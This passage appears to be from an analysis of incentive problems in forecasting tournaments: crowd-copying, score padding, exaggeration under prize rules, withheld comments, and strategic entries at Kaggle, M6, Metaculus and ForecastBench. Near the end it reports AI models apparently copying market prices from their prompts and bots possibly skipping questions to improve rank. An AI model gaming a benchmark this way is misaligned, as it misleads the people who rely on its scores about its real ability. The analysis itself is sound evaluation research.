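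### Hiding the crowd forecast

Copying became a more serious problem once there was prize money. Under the tournament rule of April 2021, a forecaster's relative score on a question was ln(f/m), where f was the probability they gave to the actual outcome and m was the crowd median's probability for it. Metaculus added up these scores and calculated each person's "take":

take = coverage × e^(total relative score)

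It then divided the prize pool in proportion to the takes.

A forecaster who always copied the median had a total of 0, and therefore a take of 1 if their coverage was complete. Most forecasters had negative totals, so this was a good result. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple copying bot would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. By the same arithmetic, ten such bots would together have won almost two-thirds of it.

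In November 2021, Metaculus responded by adding a hidden period, a time at the start of a question when the site does not show the crowd forecast. The first tournaments with a hidden period also counted coverage only during that time, so a bot that waited to see the crowd forecast had no coverage and won nothing.

A smarter bot could enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median once it appeared. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this bot in the bottom half of the field and left it with very little prize money.

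Metaculus could prevent copying by never showing the crowd forecast, but it also wants to give its partners and the public a live forecast, so it hides the forecast only at first. The hidden period lasts two or three days on most questions, though it can last weeks in tournaments. It is also meant to stop the first few forecasts from unduly influencing later ones (Metaculus).

A stricter remedy is the spot score, which counts only the forecast a person has in place at one moment, usually when the crowd forecast appears, so copying the crowd after that earns no points. Contests can also score forecasts at a fixed time. *Metaculus Hosts ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* describes a $2,500 contest that scored everyone on their forecasts as of January 21. The drawback is that people have no reason to update their forecasts later, which Metaculus normally encourages by averaging scores over time.

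The 2021 rule had another weakness, which the hidden period did not fix. Metaculus based the rule on the Kelly criterion, a betting strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth. Honest forecasts maximize the expected logarithm of the take, but the prize depends on the take itself. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 50% and a forecaster believes the probability is 60%. Reporting 60% multiplies their take by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it does not, which averages 1.04. Reporting 99% multiplies it by 1.98 or 0.02, which averages 1.20. A forecaster with a small share of the pool who wanted to win the most money on average therefore had a reason to exaggerate.

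### Ranking people by their average score

The other ranking from 2023, Peer Accuracy, is for people who study a smaller number of questions closely. Metaculus first tried ranking users by their average Peer score, but the top users had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever Metaculus set the minimum, people who exceeded it by 1 to 20 questions dominated the top ranks.

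Metaculus's solution was to add imaginary questions with a Peer score of 0 to the record of anyone who had answered fewer than 40, until they had 40. This was equivalent to dividing everyone's total by 40 or by the number of questions they had answered, whichever was larger.

The table shows why this helps, assuming that a person's Peer scores on individual questions are independent and have a standard deviation of 50 points. The two middle columns show how much the person's average varies because of luck, also as a standard deviation.

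| Questions answered | Effect of luck on plain average | Effect of luck on padded average | Expected padded average of someone who averages +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 2.5 | +2 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 6.8 | +15 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 7.9 | +20 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | +20 |

A forecaster of average skill who answers four questions needs one standard deviation of luck to reach +25 with a plain average, but ten with padding. Padding also removes the sharp cutoff, since someone with 39 questions is treated almost the same as someone with 40. But luck has its largest effect at exactly 40 questions, so many of the highest-ranked forecasters may still have answered only slightly more than that.

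Padding also leaves forecasters with a reason to skip questions. For their first 40 questions, any answer with a positive expected score raises their expected average. After that, an answer that scores below their average lowers it, so someone who has averaged +20 over 40 questions does best to skip a question on which they expect +10.

Metaculus acknowledged this problem and suggested letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, that the question should not count toward their average. It also suggested weighting questions by coverage, which it adopted in 2024. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site now divides the sum of a person's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, and treats any total coverage below 30 as 30.

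Weighting by coverage removes the penalty for joining a question late. If the forecaster with 40 questions averaging +20 joins another halfway through and performs at the same level, they add 10 points and half a question of coverage, and their average stays at +20. But they still have a reason to skip questions where they expect to score below their average.

The new formula can also reward people for withdrawing a forecast, which stops both their score and their coverage from accumulating. Suppose the same person scores at a rate of +30 for the first half of a question, then at +5 once the others catch up. Their average rises to 20.1 if they withdraw at the halfway point, but falls to 19.9 if they stay. They would do better to stay in a tournament that adds up the scores.

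### From exponential to squared prizes

The exponential rule concentrated prizes heavily. *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain's March 2024 announcement of Metaculus's new rule, reports that a single user had won more than 90% of the prize pool in some tournaments. This discouraged people who fell behind early. The new rule ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores and divides prizes in proportion to the square of that sum.

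Metaculus also considered dividing prizes in proportion to the totals, but found that this gave everyone a very small share. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* compares several other formulas using data from past tournaments. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the prize a good forecaster would win by joining halfway through, as a percentage of the prize for joining at the start.

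| Formula | Average share won by the best forecaster | Average share won by the top ten | Prize for joining halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of total Baseline score | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of total Peer score | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Peer scores, scaled to 30 questions | 31% | 65% | 3% |

These figures assume that people would have made the same forecasts under every rule.

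One argument for the Peer score was its handling of easy questions. If everyone gives 99.9% to the sun rising tomorrow, they all gain almost 100 Baseline points but no Peer points, so the question does not change how the prizes are divided under Peer scoring.

The new rule brought back some of the reward for copying, because the crowd forecast usually has a positive Peer score. If copying it earns 10 points per question and the site shows it for 80% of each question's duration, a copier can collect 800 points over 100 questions. The hidden period now only limits this gain.

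The sum also strongly rewards participation. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more than 75% of the questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot ranked 33rd against all the human entrants and also 33rd against only those 54, so everyone who beat it had answered more than 75% of the questions. The same was true of the bots in the analysis of the summer and fall 2025 cups. Some of this may reflect skill, since good forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also tended to answer more questions.

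### Whether squared prizes are "essentially proper"

Sylvain's announcement correctly says that honest forecasts maximize a person's total score. But the prize depends on the square of that total, which honest forecasts need not maximize. Properness is not among the five criteria Sylvain lists for choosing the formula.

The expected square of a quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Suppose a forecaster expects a total of 200, with a standard deviation of 50. The expected square is 200² + 50², or 42,500. If the forecaster could raise the standard deviation to 100 without lowering the expected total, the expected square would be 50,000, and the expected prize would rise by about 18%.

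For good forecasters, the formula supports Metaculus's reply that enough independent questions solve the problem. With ten times as many independent questions, the expected total rises to 2,000, but the standard deviation rises only to about 158. Doubling the standard deviation would then increase the expected prize by just 2%.

If the outcomes all depended on the same unknown, the standard deviation would also rise tenfold, to 500, and doubling it would again be worth 18%. Metaculus therefore gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

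Exaggerating a forecast also lowers the expected total. The table shows how these effects balance for someone with one question left, who believes an event has an 80% chance while everyone else says 70%. The calculation assumes that the person's share of the prize pool is small and that each forecast stays unchanged for as long as the question is open.

| Total before the last question | Questions needed to reach it at +20 each | Most profitable report | Increase in expected prize over honesty |
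|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 500 | 25 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80.5% | less than 0.001% |

With a total of 200, the forecaster does best to enter the highest probability the site allows, because a wrong answer would wipe out the total but the prize cannot fall below zero. With a total of 500, the best report is close to the honest one. The claim that the rule is essentially proper therefore holds for strong forecasters in a long tournament, but not in one with ten questions.

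As a tournament gets longer, the incentive to exaggerate shrinks more slowly for average forecasters than for strong ones. Average forecasters can expect a total near zero however many questions there are, so they win money only if they are lucky. Doubling the spread of their possible totals without lowering the expected total would quadruple their expected prize. But exaggerating lowers the expected total, and that loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the spread grows only with its square root, so a long tournament discourages them from exaggerating too.

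### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

According to the site's FAQ in August 2026, Metaculus still based tournament prizes on the squared sum of Peer scores. But for tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, it had raised the minimum prize from $10 to $50, with the money saved going to people with higher scores. The change is meant to limit administrative costs, but it also gives some people a new reason to gamble. Somebody on course for $40 will now receive nothing, so they risk no prize money by taking a gamble that might lift them to $50 or more.

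Metaculus's competition rules, updated in June 2025, address copying bots and puppet accounts (Metaculus, 2025). Each person may enter a competition only once, and anyone who enters under several identities is disqualified. Unless a competition has different rules, people may not share an account or enter as a team, and bots cannot win prizes. People may use AI tools as long as the forecasts reflect their own decisions. The rules do not forbid copying the crowd forecast by hand.

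That month Metaculus also announced updates to how it automatically withdraws forecasts. A forecast withdrawn this way stops earning Peer points, which can cost a tournament participant money if they are still ahead of the others but have stopped visiting the site.

### Keeping information back

Like other relative scores, the Peer score discourages people from sharing information. Suppose someone posts a comment that raises half of the other forecasters' log scores by 0.2. The others' average rises by 0.1, and the commenter's Peer score falls by 10 points.

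Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on a median of 9% of the questions they had answered. Nine of them had commented on 21% or fewer, and the other on 60%.

These low rates don't show that the forecasters were hiding anything. Sempere and Lawsen give no figures for other users, and the points leaderboard at the time rewarded people for answering many questions. Somebody who answers thousands of questions is unlikely to have time to explain each forecast. A more informative test would compare how often the same people comment in tournaments with and without prizes.

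One top-ten forecaster gave more direct evidence of a motive, telling Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." This is only one person's account. Sempere and Lawsen add that selection could make the problem worse, because people who share freely help their rivals and may gradually fall behind those who do not.

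They did not consider deliberately misleading information an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but warned that it could become one if the stakes grew. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Senator Debbie Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents after a dubious 2017 poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of her. A political scientist who examined the case thought the pollsters mainly wanted attention and secondarily profit.

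After a first round with few comments, the organizers of Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize, required each participant to publish at least three comments. People can meet such a requirement without revealing what they most want to keep private.

Sempere and Lawsen propose rewarding each forecaster for the crowd's accuracy as well as their own. This works only if the organizer pays each person directly according to the combined score. If the score determines how people share a fixed prize pool, the incentive to cooperate disappears, because improving the crowd forecast raises everyone's score together. But with direct payment, the organizer can't know in advance how much the tournament will cost.

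Metaculus has instead begun paying for comments separately. It splits the $5,000 prize pool of each Metaculus Cup between forecasts and the ten best comments. Metaculus says that a comment can win for its reasoning even if it pointed in the wrong direction. It stops awarding comment prizes to anyone who has reached $750. In August 2025, it also offered $5,000 for comments in its AI Pathways tournament and introduced a feature called Comments of the Week.

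These prizes give people a reason to explain their thinking without changing how Metaculus scores their forecasts. But comments in the Cup are eligible until the tournament ends, so unless the judges favor early comments, a forecaster can keep an insight private while it still improves their score and publish it later to compete for the comment prize.

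## The record of prize contests and professional forecasters

Some entrants in prize contests have explained in public why they submitted numbers other than their best estimates.

### Kaggle's college basketball contests

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US men's college basketball tournament. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that he competed against more than 440 others. Each entrant could submit two complete sets of forecasts, and prizes went to the top five.

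In an interview with Kaggle after the contest, excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf said, "I searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize." The search used two models. One estimated each team's chance of winning each game, and the other, trained on entries from 2015, predicted what the rivals would submit. Landgraf used both to simulate the tournament and the rivals' entries 10,000 times. A general-purpose optimizer was slow and gave poor results, so Landgraf drew many pairs of entries from the range that was plausible under the first model and kept the pair that reached the top five most often in the simulations.

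Landgraf estimated that a single entry containing the model's honest averages would have had a 15% chance of a prize, compared with 25% for the chosen pair. Part of that gain must come from having two entries instead of one. Accuracy also seems to have mattered more than strategy, since drawing five names at random would have given each competitor a chance of about 1%, and the honest forecasts alone would have raised that to 15%.

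Witkowski and colleagues cite the case as evidence that misreporting happens in real contests. They add that it wastes effort, because contestants spend time predicting their rivals that they could spend predicting basketball. The misreporting was fairly mild, though, since Landgraf chose only among forecasts that were plausible under the model.

Other entrants have set a few games to 0% or 100%. Kaggle scored these contests by the average log score with its sign reversed, so lower was better. A correct bet at these extremes removes the penalty for that game, but a wrong one ruins the entry. Arfa and Femiano (2015), in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, report that the winner of the 2015 contest scored 0.439 and the median team 0.489. Over the 63 games that counted, this difference adds up to 3.15. A median entrant could have closed the gap with a few all-or-nothing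 bets whose joint chance of success was about 4%, because −ln(0.043) is 3.15. A random draw among the 341 teams in the contest would have given each a 0.3% chance of winning. Nobody knew the winning score in advance, but the calculation shows why a middling entrant might gamble.

Arfa and Femiano finished 79th, and one lesson they drew was to gamble more. They wrote that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had adjusted their forecasts for a few games by hand, though this was their impression rather than a count.

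Two failed gambles are also on record. The blog post *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016) describes how Juho Kokkala took a publicly shared 2015 entry and raised Kentucky's chance of winning to 100%. The original entry finished 42nd. Kokkala's version would probably have finished in the top two if Kentucky had won all its games.

The other gamble failed because of a coding error. An entrant in the 2019 women's contest, which offered $25,000 in prizes, submitted one plain set of forecasts and meant the second to treat wins by Michigan, Michigan State and Buffalo as certain. The entrant put the chance of all three winning at about 10%. Michigan and Buffalo won, but the code had left the bets out. *Double check your work (Kaggle Women's NCAA tournament 2019)* (2019) reports that the entry was 294th out of 505 after nine games and would have been 15th with the bets. The difference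 between the entry's scores with and without the bets implies that the plain forecasts gave Michigan and Buffalo about a 23% chance of both winning.

Kaggle interviews winners, so successful strategies are much better documented than failed ones. Nobody can tell from these interviews how well gambling works without knowing how many people gambled and lost.

*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* (2016) describes 700 tournaments simulated by an entrant in that year's men's contest. All 900 virtual entrants knew the true probabilities, but each added a different amount of random noise to them. Those who added the least had the best average rank, yet the 88 most accurate never won any money. In a second simulation, with groups of differing accuracy, prize money within a group peaked for entrants who added roughly 12 percentage points of noise.

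Extremizing did much worse than noise in the same simulation. When each virtual entrant extremized by a different amount, the five who did so least won more than half of the money. Being honest helped them because few others in this field made similar forecasts. Nobody in this version was too cautious, so those five had no competition whenever favorites did worse than expected. Their average winnings suggest that they took every prize in about half of the tournaments. In the other half, the prizes were spread among the remaining 895 entrants.

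Some contests also give entrants a reason to sacrifice accuracy for a separate prize. In a US National Institute of Justice contest on predicting reoffending, one team deliberately biased its forecasts to compete for a fairness prize. *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* estimates that this worsened the team's Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.002, but the scores were so close that honest forecasts would have placed the team third or fourth among small teams in the first round.

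### Adversarial portfolios in the M6 competition

The M6 financial forecasting competition ran from March 2022 to February 2023 and covered 100 assets, half US stocks and half exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, entrants could submit probabilities for how each asset would perform relative to the others, a portfolio, or both. The organizers scored portfolios on return relative to volatility. A "duathlon" combined each entrant's forecasting and portfolio ranks. According to the University of Nicosia, its winner, the economist Filip Staněk, received $32,000.

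Staněk (2024) explains in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* that the probability forecasts were genuine and finished fourth. They were good at predicting which assets would be volatile but almost no help in predicting which would rise. Staněk found no way to earn unusual returns, and so chose portfolios for their effect on the ranking.

Someone who is behind in a contest normally wants to take more risk, but M6's adjustment for volatility made simply taking more risk useless. Staněk instead varied how closely the portfolio moved with everyone else's. The public leaderboard showed that most teams were betting on prices to rise. Betting on prices to fall (holding "short" positions) would therefore move an entrant quickly up or down the ranking, while betting on a rise would keep their place roughly steady.

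Staněk bet on all 100 assets to rise in the first four rounds. This wasn't enough for a top rank, so Staněk shorted 10 of them in the next three rounds and, as the duathlon ranking got worse, all 100 in round eight. Prices happened to fall, and the ranking improved substantially. For the last four rounds, Staněk bet on a rise again to make it hard for rivals to catch up.

A companion paper, *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024), works out the best version of this strategy. Working backward from the last round, Staněk calculated the share of short positions that gave the best chance of first place for each possible gap to the leader. The table shows how this strategy performed in simulated contests against 162 teams that chose positions at random, with a slight preference for betting on a rise.

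| Strategy | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, like the rivals | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal bets on every asset rising | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Inside information worth almost double the market's score | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Optimized for first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Optimized for the top 20 | −2.69 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

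The strategy optimized for first place had the best chance of winning but the worst average score, and it finished at the very bottom far more often than expected by chance. Betting equally on every asset had more than twice the average score of random positions but a much smaller chance of first place, because its results stayed too close to those of the other entrants.

When Staněk repeated the test with the teams' real portfolios and M6's actual prices, the chance of first place rose to 5.9%. Staněk attributes the difference to that year's poor returns, which suited an entrant who bet on falling prices.

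Even so, Staněk writes that the actual result was mostly luck. With the forecasting results held constant, winning the duathlon required a top-20 place in the investment part, and the strategy could have raised the chance of that from 12% to at most 19%. The actual entry also departed from the calculated strategy, which would have started with mostly short positions.

The other teams' portfolios fit the same pattern. Teams with a below-median share of bets on rising prices took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. These teams were also overrepresented at the bottom. The pattern held in the last quarter, when an equal bet on everything did well, so falling prices don't explain it. A statistical test found no evidence that any of the 163 teams was better than the others at investing (p = 0.926).

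We can't tell from this whether the other teams were being strategic, because a team that sincerely expected prices to fall would have submitted the same portfolio as one that wanted to stand out. We know Staněk's intentions only because Staněk described them.

### Forecasters who work for their reputation

Few professional forecasters compete for a posted prize. The income of bank economists and of analysts who predict company earnings depends partly on their reputation with clients and employers for being well informed. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models both forecasters who care about their reputation and forecasters who compete to be the most accurate. In theory, these two motives can shift a forecast in opposite directions.

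Suppose the common view is that the economy will grow by 2%, while an economist has equally reliable private evidence that points to 4%. The honest forecast is then 3%. Clients who trust the economist to be honest can work backward from 3% to the private evidence of 4%. Once the growth figure is out, they judge how good that evidence was by how close it came. Because the economist expects growth of 3%, the economist would like clients to think the private evidence pointed to 3%, which they will infer if the forecast is 2.5%.

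When the closest forecast wins a contest, the same economist should instead exaggerate the private evidence to stand out from rivals, as in Lichtendahl and colleagues' model. The table compares the forecasts, assuming that the common view and the private evidence each have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The last row assumes a very large number of contestants who all reason the same way.

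| The economist's aim | Forecast | Chance that it proves too high |
|---|---|---|
| To look well informed to trusting clients | 2.5% | 24% |
| To be as accurate as possible | 3.0% | 50% |
| To win the contest | 3.2% | 63% |

The bias in the first row cannot last if clients come to expect it. They will correct for forecasts that lean toward the common view, which gives the economist a reason to lean further. The theory predicts that the economist will then give only vague forecasts, perhaps that growth will be "above normal", which no longer lean in either direction on average. A forecaster concerned with reputation can therefore withhold information without showing any measurable bias toward the consensus.

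In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Participants acting as reporters wanted to seem well informed, and evaluators compared their reports with the actual outcome. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. For example, a reporter might have a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If everyone thinks an event is 90% likely and the clue says it won't happen, the event still has a 79% chance, so a reporter who repeats the clue will probably look poorly informed. If everyone thinks the event is 50% likely, the clue is the best guide available. Reporters were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. But the results also showed two patterns that the standard theory does not predict.

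### Whether professionals herd or stand out

Analysts whose forecasts are close together may be copying one another, or they may have read the same company report. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) therefore checked the direction of analysts' errors. A forecast above the consensus should prove too high about half the time if analysts are honest, less often if they lean toward the consensus (the table's first row), and more often if they exaggerate their differences from it (the last row). The researchers found that analysts' earnings forecasts overshot in the direction of their private information, the opposite of herding.

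This is compatible with the herding on Estimize. The Estimize researchers asked whether people use the consensus, while Bernhardt and colleagues asked whether they give it too little weight, and an analyst can do both. The forecasters in the two studies also differ, since Estimize includes amateurs with no clients to impress.

Overshooting doesn't prove that analysts exaggerate on purpose. An economist who sincerely believes that their private evidence is about 1.6 times as reliable as the common view will also forecast 3.2%. If the economist is right, the forecast will be too high only half the time, so the test can distinguish good private information from exaggeration. But if the private evidence and the common view are equally reliable, the forecast will be too high 63% of the time, the same as for an economist trying to win a contest, so the test can't distinguish overconfidence from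 strategy.

Comparing forecasters who have different incentives gives better evidence of their motives. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) argued that firms gain publicity when their economist is the most accurate in a given year, and that this works much like a winner-take-all prize. In a widely followed survey of US economic forecasters, they found that those whose employers had the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. Overconfidence alone would explain this difference only if such firms also attract or hire more overconfident economists. That is quite possible, since a firm that wants publicity has reason to hire someone with bold opinions.

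## The record of AI forecasting leaderboards

Companies and hobbyists who build AI forecasters also compete for rank, because a high place brings publicity and sometimes prize money. Two of their main public contests take opposite approaches to copying existing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench shows entrants a market price and scores them against a later one. FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for bots, hides the human forecasts that it compares the bots with.

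### ForecastBench's rules

ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions", such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from betting and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, "dataset questions", from records such as stock prices and counts of riots. Entrants get the questions at midnight and have 24 hours to answer them (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

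Entrants can gain little by choosing which questions to answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post analyzing the benchmark's data and code, reports that a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard and that blanks count as forecasts of 50%. A blank therefore scores 0.25, a heavy penalty when half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Leaving 5% of the market questions blank could worsen an entrant's average on them by as much as 0.0125, which is a large loss when the best system on the leaderboard beats the market by 0.022.

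The benchmark's original rule filled in blank market questions with the crowd forecast from the day answers were due. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that some people might find this too generous, but explains that the rule was meant to keep anyone from gaining an advantage by scraping the market websites. As of August 2026, a model that left every market question blank would have done at least as well on those questions under this rule as 239 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

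Entrants in different rounds face different questions, so the Institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score, so the adjustment in effect scores entrants on how much better or worse they do than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, much like the item response models that researchers applied to human tournaments.

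Dominus found that the adjustment makes forecasters look better on questions where the market scores poorly. When the market's Brier score on a question is 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 worse. Without a coverage rule, entrants would have a reason to pick those questions.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of a Brier score. The index is

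(1 − √Brier score) × 100

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced an index based on the Brier score because few people can say whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. On the index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The post originally said the index was strictly proper, on the grounds that it always rises when the Brier score improves. Two readers pointed out the mistake, and the post has carried a correction since March 5.

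On a single question, the square root of the squared error is the distance between forecast and outcome, so the index is the linear score, under which the best report is 100% for any event more likely than not. With many questions, the Institute averages the Brier scores before taking the root. The average of many scores varies little, and over a narrow range the square root is almost a straight line, so the incentive to misreport nearly disappears. Kučinskas and colleagues show that with only ten independent questions the best report is very close to the true probability. The table gives the best report for their example, in which every event has a 70% chance, assuming the forecaster gives the same answer to every question.

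| Number of questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 70.2% |

ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the index gives entrants almost no reason to exaggerate. It also ranks models in the same order as the Brier score does. If the Institute had taken the root of each question's score and then averaged the results, the best report would have stayed at 100% however many questions there were.

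Index values from different dates are not comparable. A difficulty-adjusted score is a difference from the market's score, so the Institute adds back the market's average Brier score before taking the square root. That average rose by more than a third between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over those months, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024.

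The changing average also affects comparisons between entrants. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI system's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters'. With August's average, the same difference in Brier scores would amount to about 33%.

### Copying the market price

Entrants to ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard can use any tools they like, and they are given the price of each market question from ten days before the deadline. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 led the language models on market questions, even though several newer models had joined. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. They concluded that several models were just copying the prices they were given.

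Copying the market price can hide real progress. On a separate leaderboard for models that are given neither the price nor any tools, the best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the separate leaderboard.

The Institute also runs its own basic models on the same questions, with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

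The table shows Dominus's figures for market questions on August 11, 2026. The edge is the improvement in average Brier score over the market price on the day forecasts were due.

| Forecast | Edge | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Price shown to entrants, submitted unchanged | −0.008 | 70.9 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system (from the company Cassi) | 0.022 | 76.6 |

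On market questions, 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no better than the shown market price, so a program that copied that price would have ranked in about the top quarter. The simple copying bot would also have done well in Metaculus's early tournaments.

Dominus then tested 527 entrants, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price entrants were shown, although the post describes it as the one they "were handed". An entrant that copied the shown price could therefore count as significantly worse. The result is still unflattering, because developers could have looked up a newer price.

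Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two entrants to beat the market price before the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). About 90 entrants were close enough to the market that they might have had no real edge or deficit, and about two of those would appear to beat it by luck. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two deserve attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by topping the ranking on largely the same data.

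None of this proves that any particular entrant copied the market price. A forecast may resemble the price because the developer included it in the prompt, because the system found a newer one, or because the system's own analysis led to the same number. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, but with so many prices near 0% or 100%, independent forecasters would often be that close too. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

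Scoring entrants against the market makes copying the market easier to see but doesn't discourage it. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that when all entrants answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each entrant's score doesn't change their ranking. A developer who cares about rank therefore has the same reason to copy as before.

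The group, which builds forecasting systems itself, therefore measured how much combining a model's forecast with the price improves on the price alone. Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, leading models improved the log score by only about 0.001 per question, with no sign that the gain was growing. Correcting a forecast from 2% to 8%, when the true probability is 8%, improves the expected score by about 50 times as much. Superforecasters added about 0.09, but this figure comes from a single round. AI systems that did their own research did somewhat better than the rest, though the difference was fragile.

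The benchmark's original design rewarded copying the crowd even more, because it scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, objected that a system could match that forecast just by looking it up. They recommended measuring a system's edge over the crowd, which the difficulty adjustment now does for market questions.

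### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi also became the first named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

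A large p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to separate them. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and they counted for as much in the overall score as 521 dataset questions. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market ran from 0.002 to 0.035, while Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was less than 0.005.

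Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objected that the Institute was comparing improving AI systems with people who had last forecast in July 2024. Those superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had found that teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the Institute had also warned that the comparison was an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time.

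Good Judgment also complained that the announcement did not discuss copying. Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". That explanation is better evidence of copying than a correlation, although it comes from a different contest and a model's account of its reasoning may be inaccurate.

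Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, in which people and current AI systems would answer the same questions. A limited search found no results from it. If the new round also shows everyone a market price, it will test who can improve on that price rather than who can forecast well without one.

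### FutureEval

Metaculus asks a team of ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the bots in a separate tournament. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, so they cannot copy them, but they can still look up a betting market on the same event.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and outside developers competed for $50,000. Professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions. On those, Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had scored −20.03. The professionals won again in summer 2026, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

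The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The individual results were less close, with nine of the ten professionals finishing ahead of every bot.

Because the ranking adds up spot Peer scores, the bot futuresearch finished 41st after answering only 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five. When bots and people competed together, the bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th by total score, but it would have come fifth by average score, ahead of six professionals. The results do not show whether its developer skipped questions on purpose, since bots can also miss questions because of technical failures.

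### Whether bot makers exaggerate to gain rank

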